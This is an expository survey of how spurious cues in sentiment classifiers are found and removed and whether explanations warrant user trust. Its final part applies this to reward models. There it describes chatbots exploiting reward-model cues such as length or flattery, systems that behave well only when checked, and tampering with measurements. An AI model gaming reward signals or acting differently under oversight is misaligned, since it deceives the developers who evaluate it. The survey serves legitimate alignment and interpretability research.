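Deleting the training reviews from which a classifier learned a spurious cue is rarely the best way to remove it, because those reviews also contain real evidence of sentiment. Rebalancing the reviews, as Zhou and colleagues did for topics, requires labeling every review for the cue.

| Repair | What someone must supply |
|---|---|
| Revised training reviews | Edits that reverse the sentiment, but no list of cues |
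| Penalty on importance scores | Marks on the irrelevant words in at least some training reviews |
| Retraining the last layer | A way to tell which reviews contain the cue |
| Deleting internal features | A judgment about which features are irrelevant |

Revised reviews look the most attractive, because the editors only have to understand sentiment. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, the revisions made words such as "horror" uninformative without anyone having to identify those words. But revisions can also make genuine evidence uninformative. For example, if an editor changes "A dull film, and half my row left early" to "A gripping film, though half my row left early", the mention of people leaving occurs once with each label. A word-count model trained on such pairs would learn to ignore it.

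Joshi and He found that this happens in practice. Training on revised examples can keep a model from learning the genuine cues that editors left unchanged. It can also strengthen an existing spurious correlation. For example, if editors usually turn praise into criticism by adding "not", the word becomes a stronger sign of a negative label. Joshi and He attribute the limited benefit on new kinds of data to a lack of variety in the edits.

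### Penalties on importance scores

The second repair uses an explanation during training. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, describe the original version, called "right for the right reasons", which minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error. In the second, *m* is 1 for parts of the input someone has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, so the term penalizes sensitivity to the marked parts. The third term keeps all the weights small.

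For the word-count model, the gradient of the score with respect to the count of "Vance" is the word's weight. Marking the name adds λ × 0.6² = 0.36λ to the training loss, so training pushes the weight towards zero. A neural network, however, could keep the penalty small if its score barely changes near the embedding of "Vance", and still give another label when a different name replaces it.

Ghitu and colleagues address this by penalising the largest gradient within some distance of the text:

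$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\varepsilon}\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\rVert$$

where ξ changes only the marked parts. Finding the true maximum takes too much computation for a large network, so they approximate it in three ways. Across image and text datasets, their method made about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods of this kind. It worked with marks on only a fifth of the training examples, and the quality of the marks mattered more than their number. This suits a cue like an actor's name, which software can mark automatically. For topic bias, someone would have to mark every word that reveals the topic, including words like "delicious" that also express an opinion.

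### Retraining the last layer

An encoder may represent both the name and the reviewer's complaint, with only the last layer giving the name too much weight. For this case, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed keeping the encoder unchanged and training a new last layer on balanced groups. If the training data have 900 positive and 100 negative Vance reviews, the developer keeps 100 of each, along with 100 positive and 100 negative reviews that don't mention the actor. The name no longer predicts the label in these 400 reviews.

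The usual version needs people to label the groups. Since UNMASK writes each cue as a line of code, Ravuru and Srivastava could form the groups automatically. They tested this on CivilComments, about 269,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, where models tend to treat a mention of an identity, such as a religion, as a sign of toxicity. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. Average results over three training runs, in per cent, were:

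| Repair | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.97 | 55.66 |
| New last layer on balanced groups | 71.84 | 72.12 |
| Whole model fine-tuned on balanced groups | 67.03 | 71.78 |
| Training alongside a model that sees only the cues | 65.96 | 64.88 |
| Erasing the cues' directions from the activations | 65.41 | 64.55 |

For BERT, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points and lowered average accuracy from 92.59% to 90.99%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with groups labelled by people. UNMASK's rules recovered six of the eight identities without seeing the identity labels, missing "male" and "female". The quality of the rules mattered, because the same repair reached only 64.80% when the groups were based on the ten single words most associated with the labels, all of which were insults.

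The repair failed on MNLI, where a new last layer lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. The best method there, a version of training alongside a cue-only model, raised accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points to 64.99%. Ravuru and Srivastava say the repair failed because a new last layer cannot reweight grammatical patterns that are spread across three labels. The repair could work or fail on topic bias in sentiment, depending on how separately the encoder represents topic and opinion.

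They also applied the repair to IMDB, using the rules that had failed UNMASK's test for reliance. Accuracy fell from 92.07% to 91.85%, so the repair did little harm, but accuracy on ordinary test reviews can't establish whether it helped.

### SHIFT and the gendered words

The last kind of repair deletes features inside the model. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), finds these features with sparse autoencoders. It works as follows:

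1. Find the features with the largest effect on the classifier's output.
2. Have a person look at each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data with those features still switched off.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could use gender instead of profession. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On test biographies with no link between gender and profession, the biased probe was 63% accurate. SHIFT with further training raised this to 93%, the same accuracy as a probe trained on balanced biographies.

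Critics later showed that a much simpler repair does as well. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training a probe. The results in per cent, where worst group means the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy, were:

| Repair | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 55 features deleted | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 features at the embedding layer deleted | 85.6 | 72.3 |
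| 55 features deleted, then further training | 93 | Not given |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5 | Not given |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The comparison is not quite even, because Marks and colleagues used layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5%, while the 93.7% comes from layer 1. But a developer who wants a good classifier can choose the layer. The second row of the table is more worrying for SHIFT, because ten features at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different words, produced most of the improvement. SHIFT may therefore have worked here largely because it amounted to deleting gendered words.

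Word deletion, however, requires someone to suspect gender first. With SHIFT, a person who has never thought about gender can find a feature for female pronouns among those that affect the output, and recognise that it is irrelevant to classifying professions. This is the advantage that matters for finding unknown cues, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers had created the link with gender themselves. A test would need people who don't know which cue is present, and preferably a cue that no short word list can remove.

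### SAEBench's removal test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test for comparing sparse autoencoders. They train a linear classifier on biased data, as in the biography experiment, and replace the human judge with a second probe that predicts the cue. The features that contribute most to this probe, usually the top 20, are the ones to delete. The score is

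$$S=\frac{A_{\text{deleted}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where each *A* is accuracy on balanced test data: after the deletion, before it, and for a classifier trained on balanced data. Zero means no improvement and 1 means a complete repair. By this measure, deleting 55 features in the original experiment would score (88.5 − 63)/(93 − 63) = 0.85.

The second probe learns from labels for the cue, so a high score shows that an autoencoder keeps the cue separate from other information, but not whether a person would have noticed it.

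The benchmark includes Amazon reviews as well as biographies. In the Amazon task, the classifier should recognise the product category, such as books or CDs, and sentiment is the cue to remove. In the biased data, for instance, all the book reviews might be positive and all the CD reviews negative. Topic bias in a sentiment classifier is the reverse problem, where product category is the cue to remove. Both problems require features that separate sentiment from product category, but removing sentiment cleanly doesn't guarantee that product category can be removed as cleanly, because an autoencoder might represent praise with a few features and product categories with hundreds.

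Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, had the best removal scores, and the basic type had the worst. For most types, larger autoencoders scored lower, possibly because they split a concept like "negative review" into many narrow features and the test deletes only 20 of them. Matryoshka autoencoders lost their advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M. These comparisons combine results from biographies and reviews, so they don't show how well any autoencoder separates sentiment from product category.

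In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) got very low scores on the biography test when they deleted 20 features from Pythia-70M, the model used in the SHIFT experiment. Their best method, which combines eight autoencoders that each learn what the previous ones missed, scored between 0.013 and 0.066 on four pairs of professions, while a single large autoencoder scored between 0.006 and 0.047. The original experiment may have reached 0.85 because it deleted more features, deleted them from several parts of the model, or had a human choose them.

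Better training may improve removal. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) fixes the dot product between the direction that detects each feature and the direction that writes it back at 1. This improved removal scores throughout on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it helped only when more than about 110 features were active at each token.

Sentiment may be a difficult concept to delete in this way. When Gadgil and colleagues picked the single feature most associated with sentiment in Amazon reviews, it separated one-star from five-star reviews with only 60% to 63% accuracy. The best single feature for identifying the language of a parliamentary document reached 92% to 94%. If sentiment is spread over many features in this model, deleting a few will leave much of it in place.

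## Whether explanations justify people's trust

Most people who use a sentiment classifier can't retrain it or delete its features. They see a label, perhaps with some highlighted words, and have to decide whether to rely on it.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model when a mistake would harm them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted if the model's quality causes it. Trust based on a polished interface is unwarranted even if the model is good, because the user would trust a worse model with the same interface just as much. The paper therefore proposes measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

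Researchers usually measure whether people accept individual labels. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Someone who accepts every label from an accurate model will usually be right, but this is not appropriate reliance because they also accept all its mistakes.

A person's accuracy can therefore improve without any improvement in judgment. Suppose a model labels a share *q* of reviews correctly, and a reader accepts a share *a* of its correct labels and a share *b* of its wrong ones. With two possible labels, rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer, so the reader's accuracy is

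$$qa+(1-q)(1-b)$$

Suppose 84% of a model's labels are right, and a reader accepts 90% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. The reader is then 82.0% accurate. An explanation that raises both acceptance rates by five points increases accuracy to 85.4%, although the reader is no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. If only half of the model's labels were right, the same explanation would leave the reader's accuracy unchanged. A study of warranted trust therefore has to measure acceptance of right and wrong labels separately.

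### Choosing and improving a classifier with LIME

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and their experiments with people were about trusting a model. They used the classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly by words such as "Posting", and trained a second one after removing many such words from the data. The original was 94.0% accurate on test posts from the same newsgroups but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. The second was 88.6% and 69.0% accurate, so anyone choosing by the usual test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

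The researchers recruited online workers with a basic knowledge of religion. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with up to six words highlighted per post, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The four groups of 100 people saw explanations from either LIME or a simpler word-removal method, for posts that were either random or selected to cover many important words. All four groups were good at choosing the better classifier, and people who saw LIME explanations of selected posts did best. No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment compares explanation methods but does not measure how much explanations help compared with having none.

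In another experiment, people improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ten people marked words first, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each of them. Five new people then worked on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the 50 classifiers this produced. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants didn't know that these pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total and removed about 200 words when LIME explained selected posts. Of those words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the users, so people largely agreed about which ones were irrelevant.

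In a third experiment, which used photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students were right to lose trust. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, by contrast, heatmaps did not lead participants to reject a faulty dog-breed classifier. But Ribeiro and colleagues' students saw no good classifier, so the result doesn't show whether explanations would also have reduced their trust in a good one.

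The same paper also tests explanations on book and DVD reviews, but with simulated users. A program marked a quarter of the words as untrustworthy and discounted every one that appeared in an explanation. Real readers have to work out for themselves which words to distrust. That was easy for "Posting", but Qu and colleagues' participants could only guess which sentiment a word like "problems" predicted.

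### Predicting a model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 answers about two models. One model labelled sentences from film reviews, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

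They used two kinds of test:

- In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again.
- In the counterfactual test, participants saw a text or record with its output and predicted the output for an edited version. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original output.

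The model was right on half of the examples, so participants could not succeed just by judging the sentiment themselves. The table shows how much explanations changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with both tests combined. Their accuracy started at an average of 62.7% for reviews and 70.7% for census records.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
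| Anchors (words or values sufficient for the output) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Steps to an edited version with another label | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only two of the 20 overlapping comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one on average. The two were LIME's gain on census records and the gain from similar examples in the counterfactual test when the researchers combined both kinds of data. The margin of error for LIME on film reviews was almost ten points either way, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit or a harmful effect.

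Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78, despite its small effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly.

One of their examples shows how word scores can fail. The model gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so nothing in the explanation indicated that replacing them would matter. Scores for the words already in a sentence cannot show the effect of adding a new word such as "devoid".

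Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) that language models' explanations helped people predict the models' outputs in news summarisation but left much room for improvement in medical suggestions.

### Judging reviews with a classifier's help

People usually use a classifier to get the right label, not to predict its output. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore measured how accurate people were when a model advised them. (Mohit Bansal, who worked with Hase, is a different researcher.) Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but in tasks where the model alone did better than the person and the model together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the model, which scored 87.0% by itself, so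 they would have done best by accepting every label.

To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and models were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law school entrance test. Each condition had about 100 participants after screening. For the reviews, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model gave advice on 50 texts and was right on 42 (84%). Participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, so blindly following the model was not enough.

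Some participants worked alone, others saw the model's label and confidence, and the rest also saw words or phrases highlighted by either LIME or a human expert. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the label and confidence. When they also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted label, they scored 88%, a difference that chance could explain. Explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing the label and confidence on book reviews or logic questions either.

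On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations for the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects partly cancel out in the average. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, though this result comes from only eight misclassified reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less.

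Showing only the model's confidence was also a strong baseline. In both review tasks, seven of the model's eight mistakes fell in the half of the texts where its confidence was lowest. Bansal and colleagues tried to build on this by highlighting evidence for both labels when confidence was low and for only the predicted label otherwise. People became less likely to accept the uncertain labels, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by an expert didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although on beer reviews 70% of those who saw the expert's version found the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence.

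Few people seem to have used the highlights to check the model. When the researchers coded participants' written answers about how they used the advice, 29 people said the explanations helped them skim and only 17 said they used them to check the model's reasoning.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies gave people different tasks and compared explanations with different alternatives.

| Study | Task | Explanations compared with | Result for text |
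|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Choose the better classifier | Other explanations | All groups did well, and LIME with selected posts did best |
| Hase and Bansal | Predict the model's output | The same examples without explanations | No significant gain |
| Bansal and colleagues | Judge a review or answer a question | The model's answer and confidence | No significant gain |

Someone choosing a classifier can look for a fault that recurs across several texts. If the word "Posting" is important to the classifier's predictions for many posts, common knowledge is enough to recognise the problem, whether or not any particular label is right.

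Predicting the model's output is harder because it requires knowing how words combine and how the model treats words the explanation does not mention. This may be why LIME helped more with census records than with film reviews. Every census record has the same fields, such as age and education, so what a person learns from one can apply to the next, whereas a new film review contains mostly different words.

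To judge a single label, a person needs explanations that look worse when the label is wrong, and highlights often don't. For example, the word-count model wrongly labels the Vance review positive, and "superb" has the highest score. The score is accurate and the word is real praise, so the explanation looks reasonable. It also draws attention away from "fell asleep", which the reader needs to notice to correct the mistake.

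### Over-reliance on language models' explanations

Over-reliance persists in studies from 2025 and 2026, although explanations now help people in some tasks. None of these studies tested sentiment classification.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions from a set of 12 and showed them prepared answers from a fictional chatbot. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The table shows the percentage of the time that people gave the chatbot's answer as their own.

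| Shown with the answer | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

The wrong answers seemed more convincing because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. In sentiment classification, the closest thing to a source is the review itself.

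In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or how much people earned. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Much of the increase in reliance with explanations came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them less convincing.

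Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations clearly helped people answer law school logic questions. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions, and ChatGPT-5's answer was right on six. People who saw only its answer were 48.5% accurate, while those who also saw its explanation were 72.5% accurate. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. This is evidence that explanations improved people's judgment and didn't just make them accept more answers, but even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

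On visual puzzles, the same researchers found no such benefit. In one experiment, 27 people solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing a model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. The results may differ because readers can check a written argument about a logic question step by step, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify.

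Warnings and other display changes are not a reliable solution. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, or advice that only implied an answer. Each change reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Marusich and colleagues describe the same experiment more favourably, saying that disclaimers tended to improve appropriate reliance.

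Explanations can also be manipulated, so a convincing one may be deliberately misleading.

### What a highlighted word can tell a user

If LIME highlights "superb" in the Vance review and its simple approximation fits the classifier well, a user may infer that the classifier tended to give a higher positive score to versions of this review that contained the word. If LIME highlights "Vance", the user has a reason to replace the name and see whether the label changes. If LIME highlights the name in many reviews, the user also has a reason to doubt the classifier as a whole, as people did when they saw "Posting".

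Even if the highlighted word, "superb", is real evidence of sentiment, the user can't conclude from the highlight that the label is right. The highlight also doesn't show that the classifier ignored the other words, that "superb" will have the same effect in another review, or what would happen if a particular word replaced it.

A user can check the label of a single review by reading the text, preferably before looking at the highlights. Bansal and colleagues suggest that showing people a model's advice only after they have answered might help them think independently, because people rely heavily on the first information they see.

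## What sentiment studies show for alignment

Developers train chatbots partly with a second model, called a reward model, that closely resembles a sentiment classifier. It reads a question and an answer and outputs a score, which should be higher for better answers. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. If the reward model relies on a spurious cue, such as length or a polite tone, the chatbot learns to produce that cue.

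### Reward models as text classifiers

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) explains. They train it on pairs of answers to the same question, where people preferred one answer to the other. If *r* is the score, the model's probability that people prefer answer *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub> is

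$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

This is the formula for a two-label sentiment classifier, with *s* replaced by the difference between two scores. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.6 points for every 100 words. A correct answer of 100 words scores 1.6 and a wrong answer of 300 words scores 1.8, so the predicted chance that people prefer the correct answer is only 45%.

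A spurious cue can do more harm in chatbot training than in a sentiment classifier, because the chatbot is trained to get a high score, while people don't write reviews to get one from the classifier. In this example, the chatbot could raise its score without limit by writing longer answers.

Real reward models respond to several such cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models that judge answers, and found an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. Sentiment can also be a spurious cue. A benchmark described in *BiasReducer* (2026) tests whether an answer's sentiment, length, assertiveness or flattery of the user sways a reward model.

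### Cues in RewardBench2

Ravuru and Srivastava also used UNMASK to search RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. The table shows some of the patterns they found. A pattern's precision is the share of answers matching it that have the predicted label.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
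| Safety | Request for personal information, answered with a refusal phrase | Preferred | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | "Sorry" or another apology | Preferred | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 | 86% |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.83 | 47% |
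| Ties | Much longer than the question | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label for answers with and without a pattern. In the Focus part, 82% of answers over 300 words are labeled "rejected", so their odds are 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. Dividing by the odds ratio of 6.39 gives odds of 0.71 to 1 for shorter answers, so about 42% of them are labeled "rejected".

The paper's main text attributes the ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals in general, but its full list shows that the ratio applies only to refusals of requests for personal information. The number is also unreliable because every matching answer was a preferred one. Without a counterexample the odds ratio would be infinite, so 161 probably comes from a statistical correction for the missing cases. Refusing such a request is also often right, so the pattern, like "excellent" in a review, is partly genuine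 evidence of quality.

Long answers are more often the rejected ones in both Focus and Ties, so a reward model that preferred short answers could do well on Focus without judging their quality. Ravuru and Srivastava present the results for length as a rediscovery of reward models' known preference for long answers, but the results point in the opposite direction.

Ravuru and Srivastava searched the data for these patterns but did not test any reward model, so their results do not show that any model relies on them. In the Precise_IF part of the data, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical filter. That part may contain no superficial cues, or it may contain some that a short piece of code cannot express.

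### Finding and removing cues in real reward models

*RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for cues in a reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. It generated explanations for the model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then tested the explanations on edited answers and discarded those that failed. Six exploitable preferences remained, including ones for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data built from these findings made three reward models more robust on two benchmarks of superficial cues and largely preserved their general accuracy.

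Removing a cue can also cause problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers suppress one cue, the chatbot's training shifts towards others that the reward model still favours. It also cites experiments in which two methods of reducing reliance on length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer. Length is sometimes real evidence of quality, just as "not" is sometimes evidence of a negative opinion.

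A better test uses pairs in which the cue and people's judgment disagree. *BiasReducer* builds such a test from ordinary chatbot comparisons. It keeps pairs where one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. This is the same idea as testing a sentiment classifier on negative reviews of films with a popular actor.

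Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, tried to avoid listing cues. They assume that hidden factors, some spurious and some genuine, generate the text. They prove that, under their assumptions, the genuine factors can be recovered from data even if it contains no proxy for the spurious ones. The guarantee depends on those assumptions, which are hard to check for real conversations.

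### Telling apart classifiers that behave alike

All of these tests require someone who can tell which answer is better. Sam Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, is concerned with cases where nobody can. Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers choose among AI systems by scoring their outputs, and the scores largely reflect what human evaluators approve of.
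2. A bad system could score as well as a good one. It might do whatever looks good to the evaluator, or behave well only when it expects someone to check.
3. If outputs cannot separate the two systems, evaluators have to examine how each system produces them.
4. Classifiers provide a simple version of this problem. Two classifiers give the same label to every available text, but only one of them performs the intended task.
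5. A person can inspect the internal features behind each classifier's labels and choose the classifier that relies less on irrelevant ones.

More exactly, let *D* be all the texts the classifier should handle and *A* the part of *D* for which labels are available. The classifiers *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> satisfy

$$f_1(x)=f_2(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in A, \qquad \text{accuracy}_D(f_1) > \text{accuracy}_D(f_2)$$

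and the task is to find out which is *f*<sub>1</sub>. In the hard version, the evaluator has no texts from outside *A*. In the relaxed version, such texts are available without labels. For example, if every available review that mentions Vance is positive and every other review is negative, a classifier that reads only the name and one that reads the opinion will agree on all of them.

Marks offers SHIFT's biography experiment as a demonstration. Of the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's output, 55 seemed to concern gender, which was a clear warning. The experiment used one classifier instead of two, but Marks thinks this made the task harder because there was no good classifier to compare it with.

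The third premise doesn't hold for an actor's name. Anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on the name can write a new review with a different name, and the two classifiers will then disagree. Marks accepts the general point in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, which recommends standard machine learning for problems that people can easily detect from behaviour. The argument is therefore strongest where people can't write a text that would reveal the problem, or can't judge the model's answer to it.

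Another doubt concerns how people learn what a feature means. A commenter on *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* pointed out that the researchers had trained and interpreted their sparse autoencoders on a broad range of text, which probably included female professors and male nurses. The experiment may therefore have been closer to the relaxed version than to the hard one. Marks replied that the biographies alone would have been enough, since a feature that is active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise. The biographies would not rule out a feature for female pronouns that refer to nurses, but Marks considers that an odd hypothesis. He concedes that such ambiguities could be more serious in larger models.

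The finding that deleting gendered words works as well as SHIFT is a more direct challenge. Marks agrees that it makes the experiment less impressive, but maintains that the conceptual argument still holds. Once someone knows about a cue, SHIFT can remove it without labelled examples that isolate it, which few other methods can do. How much this matters depends on how often developers cannot create such examples with reasonable effort.

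### "Correct" and "looks correct to a human"

SAEBench's version of the SHIFT test separates sentiment from product category. These concepts are easy to tell apart, because a person reading the texts that activate a feature can quickly see whether they all contain praise or are all about books. For alignment, the important distinction is between a correct answer and one that only looks correct to a human.

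Marks expects the method to fail completely at distinguishing a classifier that uses a feature for "true" from one that uses a feature for "smart people think this is true". If smart people are right about 99% of the statements, the two features are active on nearly the same texts. The remaining 1% doesn't help either, because the person inspecting the features probably shares the mistaken belief, so a false statement that activates the second feature will look true to them.

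Some cases may be easier. A commenter suggested that it would be a warning sign if the classifier used a feature for the asker's intelligence to decide what is true. Marks also proposes studying systems that tamper with measurements. If a program meant to report whether a diamond is still in a vault instead reports whether the camera shows one, its output should depend on features for cameras. Finding such a feature is more like finding one for an actor's name.

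A suspicious feature may not convince anyone by itself. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on its behaviour. A developer can provide behavioural evidence for a sentiment classifier by editing the cue and showing that the label changes, but this may be impossible for a system that behaves well whenever someone checks.

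### Google DeepMind's negative results

SHIFT and many similar methods depend on sparse autoencoders, but in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with them. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks missing from the detector's training data. They expected a detector based on a few interpretable features to ignore spurious cues and therefore work better on new tricks.

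An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of requests but was noticeably worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap for single features.

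The features helped find a spurious cue in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, and the researchers noticed that only the harmless requests included questions. They removed this difference and other formatting cues before training the detectors. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of the autoencoders.

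Simpler methods can also find such cues. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results without autoencoders when they looked for spurious correlations and poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that apparent advantages for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative.

Smith and colleagues decided to lower the priority of research on improving autoencoders, though they still consider them useful for exploring data and unexplained failures. Marks objects that their experiment was not a good test, because even an autoencoder that divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a better detector. A detector restricted to a few features can still rely on spurious ones. Marks thinks a fair test would let a person exclude the features that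 look irrelevant, as SHIFT does. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that a perfect autoencoder would necessarily perform better, but their conclusion rests on several failed applications, not just this one.

### A later success with reward models

Autoencoders have since done better at removing a known cue from reward models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, targeted the preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. Their method has three steps:

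1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without.
2. A program finds the ten autoencoder features that become more active with Markdown most strongly and consistently.
3. The reward model runs with those features set to zero.

They tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the easy part of the benchmark, the correct answer has the better formatting. In the normal part, both answers have the same formatting, and in the hard part, the wrong answer has the better formatting. The table shows the six models' average accuracy in per cent.

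| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average Markdown difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

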